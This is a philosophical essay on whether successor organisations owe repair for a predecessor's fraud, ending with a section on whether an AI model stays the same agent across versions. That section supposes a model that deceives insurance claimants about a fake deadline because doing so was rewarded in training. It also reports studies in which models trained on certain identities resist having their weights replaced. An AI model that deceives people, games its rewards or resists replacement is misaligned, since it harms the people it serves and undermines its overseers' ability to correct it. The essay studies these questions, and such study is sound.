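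This does not seem a good enough reason for Cedar to refuse. If you buy a half share in Susan's garage while John's car is parked inside, John can still collect his car. You may have a complaint against whoever sold you the share, but the car never belonged to the business. Someone who buys Cedar's shares is in the same position as long as Cedar still has the money. Once Cedar has paid it out, the customers should seek it from the people who received it, which becomes harder the more shareholders there are.

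## Can a successor become responsible by choosing to, and must it ever choose to?

Suppose Birch's board stops arguing about descent and tracing and writes to the customers that it takes responsibility for what Alder did. Birch could be admitting that it was already responsible, which is true only if continuity or benefit made it so. Or the letter could make Birch responsible from the day it is sent, as signing a contract would. If a letter can do this, Birch can give the customers a ground for repair simply by deciding to.

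### Making oneself responsible

Enoch thinks the second is possible. *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* starts from the blameless lorry driver whom Couto compared with beneficiaries. Bernard Williams thought the driver's special regret was fitting, and drew on it to argue that luck affects moral judgement. Enoch agrees about the regret but not about luck. He thinks the driver is not responsible for the accident, which the driver could not have prevented, but has a duty to take responsibility for it and becomes responsible by doing so.

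Being responsible here means being what philosophers now call answerable, or owing those harmed an explanation, and possibly an apology or amends, without necessarily being to blame. Goetze (2021), in *Moral Entanglement*, explains that Enoch extends Marina Oshana's idea that people are responsible for an act if they would have to justify it when asked. Enoch adds apologising and doing something to put matters right. So Birch could take on this responsibility without pretending that it had cheated anyone.

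Enoch compares taking responsibility to promising. If I promise to make you a cake, I have to make one because I meant to put myself under that obligation. Consent similarly gives someone a permission they lacked. Philosophers call the ability to change duties and permissions by an act of will a normative power, and Enoch holds that taking responsibility is another one. Because nobody can use such a power by accident, Birch would not bind itself just by honouring Alder's guarantees, whereas Lambrecht's Commitment Account left open the possibility that it would. Presumably a company would have to use the power through its own procedures, so a board resolution might do it but a call-centre worker who tells a caller "that was our fault" would not.

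The power has limits. Enoch says he could not take responsibility for Thomas Jefferson's owning slaves, because it is too far from his own agency, and saying that he took it would change nothing. At the other extreme, he is responsible for his own actions whether he accepts it or not. He calls the area in between penumbral agency. It includes the acts of one's country or one's young children, and the unforeseen results of one's own acts.

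It is not obvious whether Alder's fraud is close enough to Birch for Birch to take responsibility for it. Parents have some influence over their children, and citizens have a little over their country, but Birch had none over Alder. If influence decides the matter, the fraud is as far from Birch as Jefferson's slaveholding is from Enoch. But Enoch bases the duty to take responsibility on what Goetze quotes him as calling "ways in which we are morally required to think of ourselves". Parents should think of themselves as parents when their child has hurt somebody. A company that trades under Alder's name and runs on its rules should presumably think of itself as Alder's heir when Alder's customers write in. On that reading, the fraud is easily close enough for Birch to take responsibility for it, but probably not for Dogwood, which only bought a factory.

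### Owning what a wrong leaves behind

Sliwa, in *Taking Responsibility*, sees no need for a special power. She thinks a wrong changes what people owe each other whether or not anybody wills it, and she calls these changes together the wrong's normative footprint. The wrongdoer now has duties to apologise, explain and compensate. The victim has a right to be angry, and perhaps no longer has to trust or help the wrongdoer. Taking responsibility means owning the footprint, which involves knowing roughly what these duties are and being committed to carrying them out.

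Feeling guilty is not enough to take responsibility. In one of Sliwa's examples, John promises to go to a friend's first big stand-up show but stays on the sofa instead. He feels guilty, so when she says she is disappointed, he snaps at her and talks about his hard week. Sliwa describes excuses as a way of negotiating over the size of the footprint, and people who are still negotiating have not accepted it. If Birch expresses sorrow in the first line of its letter and then explains for four paragraphs how few of its staff ever worked at Alder, it is making excuses as John did.

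Nobody can take responsibility by doing what a wrong requires of someone else. If a teenager vandalises a neighbour's garage door, he should be the one to apologise and pay. A father who does both and expects nothing of his son has let the boy off. But wrongs also create duties for people around the wrongdoer. The father's duty is to get his son to face what he did. Sliwa gives a second example, in which a Fellow of a Cambridge college behaves inappropriately towards a young researcher. The Master of the college has to investigate, see the disciplinary process through, check whether the rules need strengthening, and apologise that the college let the researcher down. It would be bizarre for her to resign and leave the Fellow in his post.

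The Master's duties come with her office, so they would presumably be the same if she had arrived after the incident and found the complaint on her desk. That makes her a better model for Birch than the driver. Birch would have to find out what Alder knew, tell the customers, and check whether the sales director can still overrule the engineers. Sliwa also allows that people who benefit from a wrong may have to repair it, which could apply to Cedar.

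The model doesn't fully cover this case, though, because in both of Sliwa's examples the wrongdoer can still apologise for the wrong itself. Alder no longer exists. If nobody can take over its footprint, nobody can make the apology that the customers most want, unless Birch has inherited the blame, as Collins thinks it can. On Enoch's view, Birch could take on that apology. This is the clearest practical difference between Sliwa's and Enoch's accounts, and it appears only when the wrongdoer no longer exists.

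However, Enoch's power could not make Birch guilty, even if its board voted to accept the blame. The philosopher Elinor Mason has argued that people can make themselves blameworthy by taking responsibility for things they did inadvertently. Sliwa replies with the example of a woman who was assaulted and blames herself because she had been drinking. She feels responsible, but that doesn't make her even partly to blame.

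### Three things "taking responsibility" can mean

Goetze thinks "taking responsibility" can mean accepting fault, assuming new obligations or fulfilling existing ones. Someone who says "I'll take responsibility for the department coffee machine" assumes a new obligation, and from then on has to buy the filters.

Three characters show why these are hard to tell apart. Alex's teenage daughter commits an armed robbery, through no failing of his as a parent. Celia's country, under a government she didn't vote for, invades another on a false rumour of nuclear weapons. Daphnée, a Canadian, learns from old papers that an ancestor kept slaves and that the family farm stands on stolen Mohawk land. None of them is to blame. Yet if Alex shrugged and said that his daughter's crime had nothing to do with him, most people would think he had failed at something.

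On Enoch's view, Alex's failure is that he did not take on a duty to apologise and help the victims. Goetze thinks this adds a redundant step. Alex seems to do wrong simply by not apologising or helping, so he must have had those duties already. Sliwa makes the same complaint with a smaller example. You promise to meet a friend at the station, leave in good time, and arrive late because of a freak storm. If you offer no explanation, your friend is annoyed that you didn't explain, not that you didn't take on a duty to explain.

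Goetze keeps Enoch's account but places it on a scale of moral entanglement, which is how closely a person's identity and agency are tied to what somebody else did. With the closest ties short of being the same agent, a person shares the blame, as Alex would if he had told his daughter to commit the robbery. With fairly strong ties, a person already has duties to fulfil, and Goetze puts the original three characters here. With weaker ties, a person has a duty to take on such duties. With the weakest ties, a person owes nothing, as would be true of Celia if she had emigrated long ago and had hardly any connection with home.

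A scale suits organisations, which can inherit a great deal from a predecessor or almost nothing. But Goetze places a Celia who takes no interest in politics in the third group, because her citizenship matters less to who she is. She therefore escapes duties that a Celia who reads the newspapers has, and it seems wrong that not paying attention should help her. A successor could escape duties in the same way by closing its archive and forgetting where it came from. Enoch's wording avoids this problem, because how people are required to think of themselves does not depend on how they actually do. It would be better to measure Birch's entanglement by what it took over from Alder than by how much of this it remembers.

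### Gifts, promises and insurance

If Birch sent each customer some money as a goodwill gesture, it could stop paying the next year without wronging them, and they would have no right to demand to know what Alder had known. If Birch takes responsibility, they can object if it stops and can demand that information. On Enoch's account, the letter gives them this standing, while on Sliwa's they already had it, so Birch's payment was never a gift. Goetze's second and third senses differ in the same way.

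A promise is much closer to Enoch's idea, but still different from it. Birch could bind itself by promising to compensate the victims of a fraud committed by a firm it had no connection to, but it could not take responsibility for that fraud. A promise to pay 30 million is also fulfilled once the money is paid, whereas taking responsibility can bring further obligations that Birch did not choose. If new documents showed that Alder had known of the fault two years earlier than anyone thought, Birch would have to tell the customers, even though its letter included no commitment to do so. For Sliwa the resemblance to promising is weaker still, because Birch's letter would be more like admitting an existing debt than taking on a new one.

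Insurers pay for harm they did not cause because they agreed to in return for premiums. They owe the policyholder money, but nobody expects them to be sorry. Mason calls this willingness to pay "taking liability" and thinks it is as much as anyone can take on for what others have done. Sliwa imagines the Master of the college coolly offering the researcher money, even a large sum. We would say that the Master was trying to make the problem go away. This is a good objection to the idea that a successor has taken responsibility once it has paid. It is harder to say whether a company can also offer the sympathy that Sliwa asks of the Master, but its managers can at least meet the customers and answer their questions.

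### Can refusing be wrong?

Enoch thinks a person can become responsible by choosing to, and may have a moral duty to do so. He thinks something is wrong with citizens who only point out, correctly, that they are not responsible for what their country did. Whether someone has this duty can depend on luck, since a driver who hits someone has it and one who swerves in time does not. Enoch does not find this mysterious, because luck affects most of our duties.

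Janna Thompson reaches a similar result from what people already do. Her argument, which Collins summarises, goes like this:

1. Each generation makes commitments that it expects its successors to keep, such as treaties.
2. It can't consistently expect this of its successors while refusing to bear what its own predecessors left.
3. So it has to bear the consequences of what its predecessors did, which includes repairing their wrongs.

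In *A Sorry Challenge*, a review of the 2002 book in which Thompson sets this out, Dunn argues that we can expect later generations to remedy injustices done to us only if we remedy those that earlier generations left. Thompson (2004) discusses such promises as posterity-binding commitments.

If Birch issues thirty-year bonds, offers ten-year guarantees and promises its staff pensions, people accept these commitments because they expect whoever runs the business later to honour them. Birch would be inconsistent if it relied on that expectation while dismissing what Alder owed as a thing of the past. It could avoid the inconsistency by making every commitment lapse when the business changes hands, but it would then struggle to find lenders.

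The weak step in this argument is the one from keeping promises to repairing wrongs. Birch could say that it expects its successors to honour contracts, which people signed and paid for, but has asked nobody to answer for its crimes. Dunn notices a related gap in Thompson, whose main examples are the Māori and the Cherokee, who made agreements with the British. Thompson says less about Indigenous Australians, who have no formal agreement to point to. The argument covers Alder's customers more easily, because they bought something and Alder broke its side of the bargain. The neighbour whose ceiling came down when the kitchen above flooded had no dealings with Alder. The argument covers her only if people want their successors to repair injuries as well as keep promises. Most of us probably do want that, at least when we imagine being the one injured.

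Collins has two objections to Thompson. The first is that her argument passes on obligations but not culpability, which is true and means that it supports compensation better than apology. The second is to one of her tests for whether a state's responsibilities survive a political upheaval, which asks whether the governed have continued to consent to the government. The governed change with each generation, and Collins does not see why a parent's consent should give a child responsibilities.

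She is right about that test, but her objection doesn't defeat the argument from consistency, which relies on what the present generation does. Birch is bound because it sells guarantees itself, whatever Alder's directors agreed to. For the same reason, the argument doesn't apply to a successor that makes no long-term commitments, such as a company set up to sell off old stock and close within the year.

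Thompson's aim is reconciliation, and Dunn reports a consequence that many readers will dislike. If the two peoples now get on well, there is no moral basis for a claim, even if nobody ever repaired the wrong. That may suit nations, which have to go on living beside each other. Applied to Alder's customers, it would favour those who had stayed angry and leave out those who had made their peace, though customers should not lose their claim because they got over the loss.

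### Advice for organisations with a past

Management scholars have turned the same question into practical advice. Vives-Gabriel, Schrempf-Stirling and Coraiola (2024), in *Dealing with Organizational Legacies of Irresponsibility*, are concerned with unethical decisions by past generations of managers that still do harm today. They borrow from transitional justice, the study of how societies deal with the aftermath of dictatorship or war. Vives-Gabriel (2025), in *A framework for dealing with corporate legacies of irresponsibility*, sets out their advice. An organisation should first establish what happened, who suffered and how it was involved, and listen to the people affected instead of trying to control the story. Four kinds of response can follow:

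- Retribution, in which the organisation gives something up, such as profits or a contract.
- Reparation, which may be money, an apology, a memorial or a new name for a building.
- Reintegration, which means improving the prospects of the people harmed or their descendants, for example through scholarships.
- Reform of the policies and culture that made the wrong possible.

Self-imposed retribution is unusual among these responses, since most accounts of repair leave punishment to others. The chemical company Degussa, which had profited from supplying poison gas to Nazi death camps, faced a backlash when it won a contract to supply materials for a Holocaust memorial. Vives-Gabriel suggests that it could have withdrawn, or donated the materials without seeking publicity. Either would have been more decent than taking the fee. But a company that quietly gives up a contract has not made itself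 answerable to anyone, and if nobody hears of it, the survivors are no better able to question the company. This kind of sacrifice therefore needs to be combined with some of the other responses.

Vives-Gabriel says an organisation should do any of this because its success today rests on what earlier generations built, and those who inherit profits also inherit responsibilities. Organisations also carry memories and values from one generation to the next. These are looser versions of the grounds of benefit and continuity. There is also a commercial reason, since the public remembers and silence damages a brand. That is often true of famous cases, but Alder's customers are a scattered group with ruined kitchens, and Birch's marketing department could reasonably conclude that ignoring them would cost very little.

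Vives-Gabriel also describes how Georgetown University, which sold 272 enslaved people in 1838 to stay open, pledged $400,000 a year for their descendants. Students voted to fund it with a charge of $27.20 each per semester. Those students seem to have chosen to take responsibility, but later classes had no vote. Any argument that later students should pay must therefore rely on something other than their own choice, and Collins's objection about inherited consent applies in full.

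### Optional or required?

Anyone who thinks taking responsibility can by itself create a duty to repair faces a dilemma. If taking responsibility is optional, the customers can't rely on Birch to write the letter and have no complaint if it doesn't. If it is required, something must explain why the requirement falls on Birch and not on an unrelated bakery. The explanation will be that Birch continues Alder or gained from it, but then that tie seems to create the duty, and the letter only acknowledges it.

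Sliwa challenges Enoch to explain why the unlucky driver must take responsibility when the bystanders don't have to, if he is no more responsible than they are. Her own answer is that he did wrong, because we have a duty not to injure people, however careful we are. His bad luck excuses him from blame, but he still owes the family an apology. This is convincing about the driver, but it doesn't apply to Birch, which injured nobody. A successor therefore needs some other connection to the wrong before it must take responsibility.

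Enoch can accept that a tie grounds the duty to take responsibility and still hold that taking it makes a difference. We sometimes have a duty to make a promise, and making it still creates a claim that didn't exist before. An employer who asks somebody to sell their house and move across the country, for example, ought to promise them at least a year's work. Until the employer does, the recruit has no claim to that year, only a fair complaint that the employer hasn't offered it.

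This helps Birch only if the letter settles something that the tie leaves open. Virginia Held's example of three pedestrians shows what that could be. They all ought to help the trapped man, but none of them in particular has to hold the tourniquet. Once one of them says "I've got this" and the others run for an ambulance, she can't leave. The customers are in a similar position with Alder's successors. Birch has the records and the name, Cedar has the money, and each can say with some reason that it is not obvious who should open the files or answer the customers' letters. Having a dead firm's records does not make anyone guilty or rich, but it may still be enough of a tie to require Birch to step forward, because the customers have nowhere else to write.

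Customers will act on Birch's letter. They may send Birch their only copies of the receipts and let the deadline for suing Cedar pass. If Birch then stops replying, it has wronged them again, and arguably treated them worse than if it had never written. Enoch makes a similar point about the driver. One who never visits the injured child fails to take responsibility, while one who visits once and never comes back fails to live up to the responsibility he took on. Goetze replies that the second driver has carried out more of his duties than the first. On that view he is the better of the two, which may be right if the child expected nothing, but seems wrong if the child spent a month waiting for him to return.

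Goetze could still say that the child's hopes explain the extra wrong, as they would if a stranger had raised them, and that no special power is needed. That may be right, but a stranger would not have had to start visiting, and Enoch's account explains both why the driver had to start and why he couldn't then stop.

On this reply, taking responsibility can be more than an acknowledgement, but only in a limited range of cases. Where the tie is strong, as it would be if Birch had inherited Alder's blame, Birch's letter only acknowledges what was already true. Where there is no tie, the letter is at most a promise. In between, it turns a loose duty to take responsibility into debts that particular people can claim. If Birch refused to write the letter in one of these middle cases, the customers could rightly blame it, but, strangely, on this ground alone they would have no claim to any of its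 30 million.

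## What happens when the three grounds pick out different parties?

If Birch is still Alder, or has inherited its blame, it owes the customers the whole 100 million. Alder gained only 60 million, but Goodin and Barry hold that a wrongdoer must make its victims whole even when this costs far more than the wrong brought in. Birch has 30 million. Cedar isn't to blame, so it owes at most the 40 million it received. Dogwood, which paid a fair price for its factory, owes nothing. The customers are still short:

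100 million lost − 30 million from Birch − 40 million from Cedar = 30 million unpaid

Birch still owes the last 30 million, because being unable to pay a debt doesn't cancel it. If it stays in business and earns 5 million a year, it could finish paying in six years. If it closes, nobody owes the money any more, and the customers will get it only if somebody chooses to take on the debt.

Goodin and Barry suggest that the public should cover the loss. People who didn't know whether they would one day be victims, or innocent recipients of tainted money, would sensibly accept a small extra tax to avoid a ruinous loss. Taxpayers in such a scheme are insuring one another and are not answerable for the fraud. But a government that had certified Alder's product as safe might reasonably take responsibility for what followed.

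The 100 million may also be slightly too high. Goodin and Barry think victims may have to bear losses they could easily have avoided, so a customer who watched the kitchen flood without turning off the water might not be entitled to the full repair bill.

### Who should pay first?

Goodin and Barry put the wrongdoer first, then anyone complicit in the wrong, then innocent beneficiaries. In the original case this order makes no difference, because Birch and Cedar together can't cover the loss and each has to pay all it can or must. The order matters when they have more than enough between them, as they would if Birch had 80 million. If Birch paid first, it would pay all 80 million, and Cedar would add 20 million and keep the other 20 million of its gift. If Cedar paid first, it would pay all 40 million, and Birch would pay 60 million and keep 20 million.

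The wrongdoer should clearly pay first while the people who did the wrong are still in charge. It is less obvious that Birch should, since nobody there cheated anyone. Paying would leave Birch poorer than if Alder had sold a sound product, whereas Cedar would lose only money it would not have had in that case. If Birch is only descended from Alder, it seems fairer for Cedar to pay first. But if Birch is the same party as Alder, it chose to give the 40 million away, and someone who gives away stolen money shouldn't be able to make his victims recover it from the recipients. So the order of payment depends on which version of continuity is right.

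Suppose Birch has 100 million and pays the customers in full. Cedar then owes them nothing on either Butt's view or Wiens and Barry's, but it might owe Birch. If Birch had no part in the fraud and paid because it took responsibility, it would be like a government that had compensated the customers, and could perhaps ask Cedar for 40 million. If Birch is Alder, it would be asking Cedar to return a gift Birch itself had made. On the descent view, it is unclear whether Birch could ask for the money, since it would be to blame for the fraud but would not have made the gift.

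Its limit would no longer protect Cedar if its directors had known where the money came from. Wiens and Barry discuss a man who learns that his firm discriminates against women and accepts a promotion anyway. They expect greater sacrifices from him than from a man who didn't know. If Cedar had known, it would be close to a receiver of stolen goods, and might have to put some of its own money towards the missing 30 million.

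### Changing the facts

Suppose Cedar knew nothing and spent the whole gift on a festival it would not otherwise have held. It can plead change of position, so it owes only what the festival was worth to it. The customers are then 60 million short if the festival was worth 10 million to Cedar, and 70 million short if it was worth nothing. On the view of Huseby, who rejects the beneficiary pays principle, they would be 70 million short even if Cedar still had the gift. But if Cedar spent the gift on wages it would have paid anyway, it saved 40 million of its own money and cannot plead change of position.

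None of this affects Birch, which owes 100 million whatever Cedar did with its share. If a court appoints an administrator who rewrites Birch's procedures before the customers ask for repair, anyone who judges by legal identity would say that the administrator made no difference. On the descent view, the change reduces Birch's blame but, as with Collins's revolutions, removes it only if it bypasses the old resources completely. Replacing the safety manual but leaving the bonus scheme and the sales department unchanged would not remove the blame.

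Collins says that blame comes in degrees but doesn't explain how to convert a degree of blame into a sum of money. If half the blame means half the debt, Birch owes 50 million. Since it has only 30 million, the customers would get the same amount today as if it owed the full debt, but they would have a smaller claim on its later earnings. Half the blame could also mean that Birch deserves less resentment but still owes the full debt, as might someone whose slight carelessness burns down a house.

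If the administrator replaced everything that mattered, Birch would owe nothing as a culprit. The customers would get only Cedar's 40 million, leaving them 60 million short. Tracing would reduce the shortfall to 40 million if Birch's money came from Alder's savings. Nobody would owe the customers an apology unless Birch took responsibility for the fraud.

### What the customers can demand

The three grounds differ in what they give the customers, even where the sums happen to match.

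| Ground | What it can yield | Limit | Can the customers demand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Apology, explanation and full compensation | The whole loss, 100 million | Yes, if the successor is to blame |
| Inherited benefit | Return of the gain | What the successor received, 40 million for Cedar | Disputed |
| Taking responsibility | Explanation, and possibly an apology or amends | Whatever answering for the wrong requires | Only once the successor has taken responsibility |

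A court could make Birch read out an apology but couldn't make it sincere. Payment is easier to enforce, but philosophers disagree about whether anyone may force Cedar to pay. Bazargan-Forward (2020), in *What do the Innocent Beneficiaries of Wrongdoing Owe?*, describes the beneficiary's duty as owed to the victim and enforceable by others. Goodin and Barry also think the victim has an enforceable claim to the gains. Butt left the question open in 2014. If Cedar's duty is only a matter of fair shares, as *On corrective and distributive requirements* argues, it is less clear that Cedar owes the money to these customers in particular.

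### When two grounds meet in one party

Suppose Alder had given the 40 million to Birch instead of Cedar. Birch would have 70 million and would be both the culprit and the holder of the gain. Adding the two debts would make 140 million, which can't be right because the customers lost only 100 million. Handing over the 40 million would count towards the 100 million, because both duties are to repair the same loss.

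The second ground would still help the customers if they couldn't show that Birch had inherited Alder's blame, because they could claim the 40 million anyway. This ground would also matter if Birch owed its bank 50 million. The bank could fairly compete with the customers for the 30 million that Birch raised itself, but it would have a much weaker case for the 40 million, since Birch should not pay its debts with the customers' money.

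If a wrong brings in more than it costs the victims, the party must give up the larger amount. If Alder had gained 140 million and passed it all to Birch, Birch would owe the customers 100 million. On Goodin and Barry's view, it would also have to give up the other 40 million, though not to the customers, whose loss it would already have repaired.

One party's apology doesn't remove another's duty to apologise, and Wiens and Barry think a wrongdoer may still owe the victim something after the government has paid in full.

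### Who can apologise?

Collins reserves apology, redress and reconciliation for culpable parties because these acts restore relations between them and the people they wronged. Cedar never wronged the customers, so it has no fraud to apologise for.

Other accounts extend duties of repair well beyond wrongdoers, and *Contemporary Rights and Duties of Apology for Historic Injustice* (Butt, 2024) sorts them into three kinds. On a Same Identity account, the wrongdoer still exists and owes the repair itself. On a Transmission account, heirs inherit the wrongdoer's liabilities along with the estate. On an Expansion account, people owe repair because of their relation to the wrong's lasting effects, or because they have committed further wrongs themselves. The beneficiary pays principle is an Expansion account. Butt observes that the duty to apologise tends to disappear as we move from the wrongdoer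 to other parties, while duties of compensation, truth-telling, commemoration and reform can remain. It is much easier to argue that innocent beneficiaries should give up a gain than that they should apologise for having had it forced on them. Butt and Collins therefore largely agree about Cedar.

Butt and Collins disagree more if Birch is a different organisation from Alder. Butt thinks it unfair for heirs to inherit more debt than the estate is worth unless they agree to it. Under this rule, if someone inherits a house worth 30 million and debts of 100 million, the creditors can take the house but not the heir's future wages. Birch would likewise owe no more than the value of what it took over from Alder. But if Birch is culpable, as Collins thinks it can be, it is not clear that its later earnings are exempt.

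The rule is clearly right for children, who don't choose their parents. It is more doubtful for companies, because Alder's directors could move the name, the staff and the procedures into a new company with very little money and leave the debt behind. Butt's exception for heirs who agree to take on the debts also means that Birch's letter taking responsibility could bind it to pay more than it inherited.

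An apology is harder to transfer than money. Butt imagines that you damage someone's car and go to apologise, and the owner tells you to make all the reparation to a neighbour instead. You could pay the neighbour, but it is hard to see what apologising to the neighbour would mean. It would be just as strange to send your own neighbour to apologise for you.

Butt was responding to a book by the philosopher Andrew I. Cohen, which discusses a killing in New York in 1889. Patrick Lavin, a policeman, beat the janitor Casper Pfost to death in front of Pfost's wife while visiting a saloon owner who had not paid off corrupt officers. The district attorney dropped the charges four years later. In 2014 Lavin's great-great-grandson Terrance told the story after tracing one of Pfost's descendants. Butt thinks Terrance Lavin owes no apology but the New York Police Department does, because Patrick Lavin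 was on official business and the department mishandled the case and still exists.

Cohen's reply, *Rights and Duties of Apology* (2024), reports that Terrance Lavin thinks it "impertinent" to apologise for an ancestor's actions. Cohen doubts that he has any special duty of repair, and thinks his 2,500-word article probably did more good than a plaque would. This seems the right model for Cedar, which could publish what it knows about the 40 million without claiming guilt it doesn't have.

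According to Butt, Cohen also allows in the book that heirs might inherit a limited duty to identify the wrong and acknowledge that their ancestor was to blame. If Birch is Alder's heir but is not itself to blame, it may owe no further apology. The customers would at least get the facts from the company that holds the records, but they would still not have heard anyone say "we did this".

Even a culpable organisation needs a person who can speak for it. Wringe (2024), in *Who Are "We" to Apologize?*, agrees with Cohen that collective agents can, and sometimes should, apologise for their wrongs. In Cohen's example, Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, turned to face the families of people who had died in its aircraft and apologised to them at a congressional hearing in June 2024. Cohen counts this as Boeing apologising, because the company's rules gave Calhoun the authority to speak for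 it. But Cohen thinks that Boeing's remorse might not be genuine if Calhoun were secretly pleased, or if most shareholders were indifferent to safety. Birch's managers would likewise need more than a board resolution, because customers could reasonably say that Birch wasn't sorry if its sales department were still laughing about the flooded kitchens.

A successor that is innocent of the old wrong can also commit a new one. Cohen holds that people implicated in continuing an injustice owe repair as wrongdoers, whatever their ancestors did. If Cedar had known the truth and kept the customers waiting for ten years, it would therefore owe them an apology for the delay, though still not for the fraud.

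## Does an AI model remain the same agent from one version to the next?

Suppose the wrongdoer is an AI model rather than an organisation like Alder. A developer, Fir, releases a model, Elm 1, which an insurer uses to handle claims. Elm 1 tells thousands of people that they have missed a deadline that does not exist. It writes in its reasoning that the deadline is invented and that closing claims quickly earned high scores in training. Fir later replaces Elm 1 with Elm 2, and the claimants want an explanation and an apology. They could ask Fir, which is an organisation like any other. Whether they could also ask Elm 2 depends on how Fir made it and on what exactly deceived them.

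### Five ways to follow a model

Fir might make Elm 2 by training Elm 1 further, which would start from Elm 1's weights and adjust them. A short round of fine-tuning leaves most of what the model has learned in place, possibly including the habit of inventing deadlines. Elm 1's conversations with the claimants don't carry over, because using a model does not change its weights. Elm 2 would have information about the claimants only if Fir supplied it.

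Fir might instead train a new model from scratch and give it the old name. None of the weights would carry over, but Fir would keep its engineers, its methods, much of its data and perhaps its way of scoring claims. If Fir still rewards quick closures, the new model may learn the same trick without inheriting it from Elm 1.

Another company could distil Elm 1 by training its own model on Elm 1's answers. The student gets no weights and no name from Fir, but it may pick up whatever habits show in the answers. (It may also save the company a great deal of money, which raises a question of benefit, not identity.)

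If Fir publishes Elm 1's weights, strangers can download and alter them. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) altered five published models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma-4-31B, by keeping the original weights and training a small addition to them. Almost everything inside the models carried over, and the original developers had no part in the change.

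Someone could also keep a persona, meaning the name, values and manner that a model adopts, and change the model underneath it. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. In every session, software gives the model a document with a fixed sentence about who Ada is and a list of eleven values, along with relevant notes from earlier sessions. None of this is in the model's weights, so the people who run Ada could send the same material to another company's model. Ada's name, declared values and records would carry over, but the new answers would come from a network that wrote none of the old ones.

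### What "the same AI" might refer to

Hao and Ho defined different things a model's "I" could refer to, with rules for when each stays the same and when it ends. They wrote these definitions to study behaviour, but the definitions lead to very different answers about who deceived the claimants.

If the agent is a single conversation, meaning one running process and its context, it ends when the process does. On this view, thousands of short-lived agents each deceived one claimant, and no later version could be the same agent as any of them. If the agent is the weights, every copy of Elm 1 is the same agent, but any change to the weights makes a different one, so Fir could clear the model of blame by training it for another minute.

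If the agent is the lineage, all the Elms are one agent until the last of them is gone. Elm 2 is then a culprit, but so is an older Elm that Fir released a year before the deception. If the agent is a persona, which is roughly what Hao and Ho call preferences, anything with the same preferences is the same agent. A rival's distilled model would then be Elm 1 if it were similar enough, but similarity alone doesn't make two models one agent.

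The remaining candidate is the whole system. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) treats a long-running agent as a combination of identity, memory and executable code. The model and the software that runs it are replaceable, even though they shape how the agent behaves. The paper asks, did the agent "migrate or die" when someone swapped the model? It answers in practical terms, by describing what engineers must preserve, and makes no claim about personhood or metaphysics. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tests how well different models keep to one declared identity, but it doesn't follow a single agent from one model to another.

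There is evidence that an agent's files are not enough to preserve its identity. In February 2026 a personal agent named Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, began to refer to Paul as somebody else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the incident to a software fault that sent the persona's description only at the start of a session. On later turns the model had the whole conversation but no instruction to be Paul.

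Fraile Navarro recreated the fault in 40 sessions that included automated check-ins, and 37 of them went wrong in some way. None of the 20 sessions that kept the description on every turn did. The persona also survived in all 20 sessions where the agent had a rich conversation with a person just before the description disappeared. But some agents that seemed to have recovered had not. When asked who the user was talking to, only 1 of 18 recovered agents answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 in the comparison group.

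If Paul had lied to the user that morning, the agent that answered in the afternoon would have had the same weights and a full record of the lie, but it might still have attributed the lie to someone else. This makes it hard to treat memory as enough for being the same agent, or to rely on an agent's own account of whether it is the same one.

### What models answer when asked

In *The Artificial Self* (2026), Raymond Douglas and colleagues tested which identities models prefer. They gave each model a description of itself in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions for a conversation, then asked it to rate on a five-point scale how much it would like to switch to each of several alternatives. The seven descriptions included one that identified the model with its weights and one that identified it with its character. One control, the weights description with contradictions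 added, scored far below everything else. Douglas and colleagues suggest that a network trained to predict text can work more easily with a coherent identity.

A follow-up tested five models on contradictory versions of six identities and collected 29,400 ratings. Coherent descriptions again scored better on average than the contradictory versions. But when a model started with a contradictory description, that description got the highest average rating in 36 of 48 set-ups. Two of the less capable models, GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, accounted for most of this. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions, though it sometimes found reasons to keep the description anyway. The preference for coherence is fairly robust, but models also tend to favour whatever identity somebody has just given them.

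Hao and Ho trained identities into models. For each identity, they wrote 1,200 short question-and-answer pairs defining what "I" referred to and when it ended, and removed anything that expressed a wish, a plan or a value. In hypothetical choices, models trained to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to replace those weights and delete every copy 45 percentage points more often than the untrained models did. They approved of being replaced in 74% of answers when an identical copy would take over their work, against 18% when the replacement was an unrelated model.

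When asked whether an identical copy running elsewhere was itself, a model without this training answered yes less than 1% of the time. The figure rose to 70% after training on the weights definition and was 0% after training on the conversation definition. Although the questions were forced-choice and Hao and Ho ran the training with only one random seed, the results show how easily a developer could settle the matter in its own favour. If Fir expected claims, it could train Elm 2 to identify with a single conversation, and Elm 2 would tell the claimants that it had never met them. We would not let Birch's managers decide whether Birch was Alder by writing the answer in the staff manual.

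### Is a model's identity a convention?

Model identity might not be a fact that anyone could discover. Glukhov (2026), in *Position*, argues that neither behaviour nor internal structure settles whether two trained models are the same. Testing can prove that two models differ, but it can't prove that they are the same, because they may respond differently to an input nobody has tried. Comparing their weights doesn't settle the question either, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, an engineer can arrange ten units in a layer of a simple network in 3,628,800 ways without changing what the network computes, as long as each unit keeps its connections. If an agent were identical to its exact weights, each arrangement would be a different agent.

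Glukhov concludes that people who call a retrained model "the same" should state which standard they are using, since a model can be an update by one standard and a new model by another. This is sensible advice for engineers and regulators, but it is worrying as an account of blame, because Fir could call Elm 2 an update in its advertisements and a new model in its replies to the claimants. A public body could prevent this by setting one standard for everybody. But, as with Alder and Birch on the company register, a rule about what counts as the same doesn't yet give a reason to hold one thing to account for the other.

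Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argues against the view that AI systems lack real conditions for persisting. On this account, a system is the same at two times if three things match:

1. It does the same job.
2. It is subject to the same list of commitments, such as staying above a certain accuracy.
3. It has the same overall level of trustworthiness, which depends on how well it keeps those commitments.

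In Ferrario's toy example, accuracy is the only commitment. A system scores 1 if its accuracy is 90% or more, and 0.5 if it is between 70% and 90%. So it remains the same system if its accuracy falls from 99% to 91%, but not if it falls from 91% to 89%.

The account gives definite answers about some of the routes. When a company fine-tunes its assistant for a second country and adds a new safety commitment, Ferrario cautiously sides with the engineers who say that there are now two systems. When a faulty fitness app gets a new model that restores its old standard, Ferrario says that the app is a new system. The repaired app matches the original on all three points, so the break between them must be what makes it a new system.

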